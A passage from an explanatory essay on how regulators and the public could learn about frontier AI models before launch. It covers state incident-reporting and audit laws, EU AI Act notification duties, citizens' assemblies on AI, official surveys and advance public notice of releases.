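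New York's law requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is very little for the companies involved, since these duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois law could reveal more because it requires annual audits of whether companies do what they have promised. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much voters learn will depend on how much of the auditors' findings becomes public. Congress could also weaken all three laws by overriding them. In June, Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

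The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator early warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the law's computing threshold, which can be well before a launch. Developers that follow the accompanying code of practice also describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. However, most of the duties apply to models on the European market, and a model that a company in California uses only for its own research may never reach that market.

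Legal powers don't guarantee early access. PPC Land reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, nearly two months after the model's announcement in April.

### Ways to inform the public without a launch

Most of these rules inform officials. Citizens' assemblies, regular surveys and public notice of coming models would involve the public more directly.

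A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and discuss a question before voting on recommendations. In the best-known example, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering the country's abortion law. Of those voting, 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly had anticipated the public quite well on an issue that politicians had avoided for decades.

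There have been smaller trials on AI:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that about half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own, and that a model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at language and mathematics.
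- Later that year Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots online. Most participants in each country thought that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.
- In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium met over three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

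These trials show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and that a company can turn their views into a working model, but not that the public can restrain a company. Anthropic and Meta chose the questions in their own trials, and neither asked whether to release a model or stop training one. OpenAI can also make several releases in the time an assembly needs to get started. So it makes more sense to ask an assembly for standing principles, such as which discoveries a company must report, than for a verdict on the latest model.

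Regular official surveys would be cheaper. The British government has surveyed attitudes to data and AI roughly once a year since 2021, which is too infrequent to separate the effects of one launch from those of the next. A quarterly survey of 5,000 people could detect a change of about 3 percentage points between rounds. It could also measure salience and, by showing a random half of respondents what official testers had recently found, measure how people react to an ability they have not yet seen in a product. But a government can ignore survey results it dislikes.

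Published notice of coming models would give people time to react before a decision. When the American framework was in its early stages, some officials compared it to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. For some new drugs, the FDA publishes the evidence and holds a public meeting of outside experts before it decides, although it doesn't have to follow their advice. AI developers could publish their test results and plans a month before a release, with dangerous details removed.

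Advance notice of a release would reveal the company's plans to rivals, and the company would no doubt use it as advertising. The notice would be of little use unless somebody had the authority to delay the release in response to objections. It also wouldn't cover a model that the company never intends to release, unless the duty to give notice began when the company first deployed the model internally.

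### Is the public fit to oversee AI?

The American journalist Walter Lippmann would have doubted the value of most of these proposals. He argued in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that citizens have neither the time nor the knowledge to direct policy on technical subjects. Some evidence about AI supports this. Most Americans got at least one answer wrong in Pew's quiz about everyday uses of AI, and many local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

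Opinions can also change a great deal once people learn more. In 2019, researchers at Stanford brought 523 American voters together for a weekend of briefings and discussion. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to come legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Safety testing of AI models is a less familiar issue than immigration, so a poll about it may measure little more than first reactions.

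Americans' overall concern about AI has been much steadier than their confidence in the government to regulate it, which has shifted with the party in power. That is a reason to give oversight to bodies whose political control doesn't change after an election.

Lippmann still thought citizens could judge whether decision-makers were following fair rules and submitting to inspection, even when they couldn't judge the decisions themselves. Most of what Americans tell pollsters they want from AI policy concerns such rules and inspection. The 86% who said companies should meet independent safety standards didn't need to know how to write one. But to hold anyone to that demand, they would need to know which standards exist, who checks them and whether a company has failed. For the American framework, they can't even find out which standards exist.
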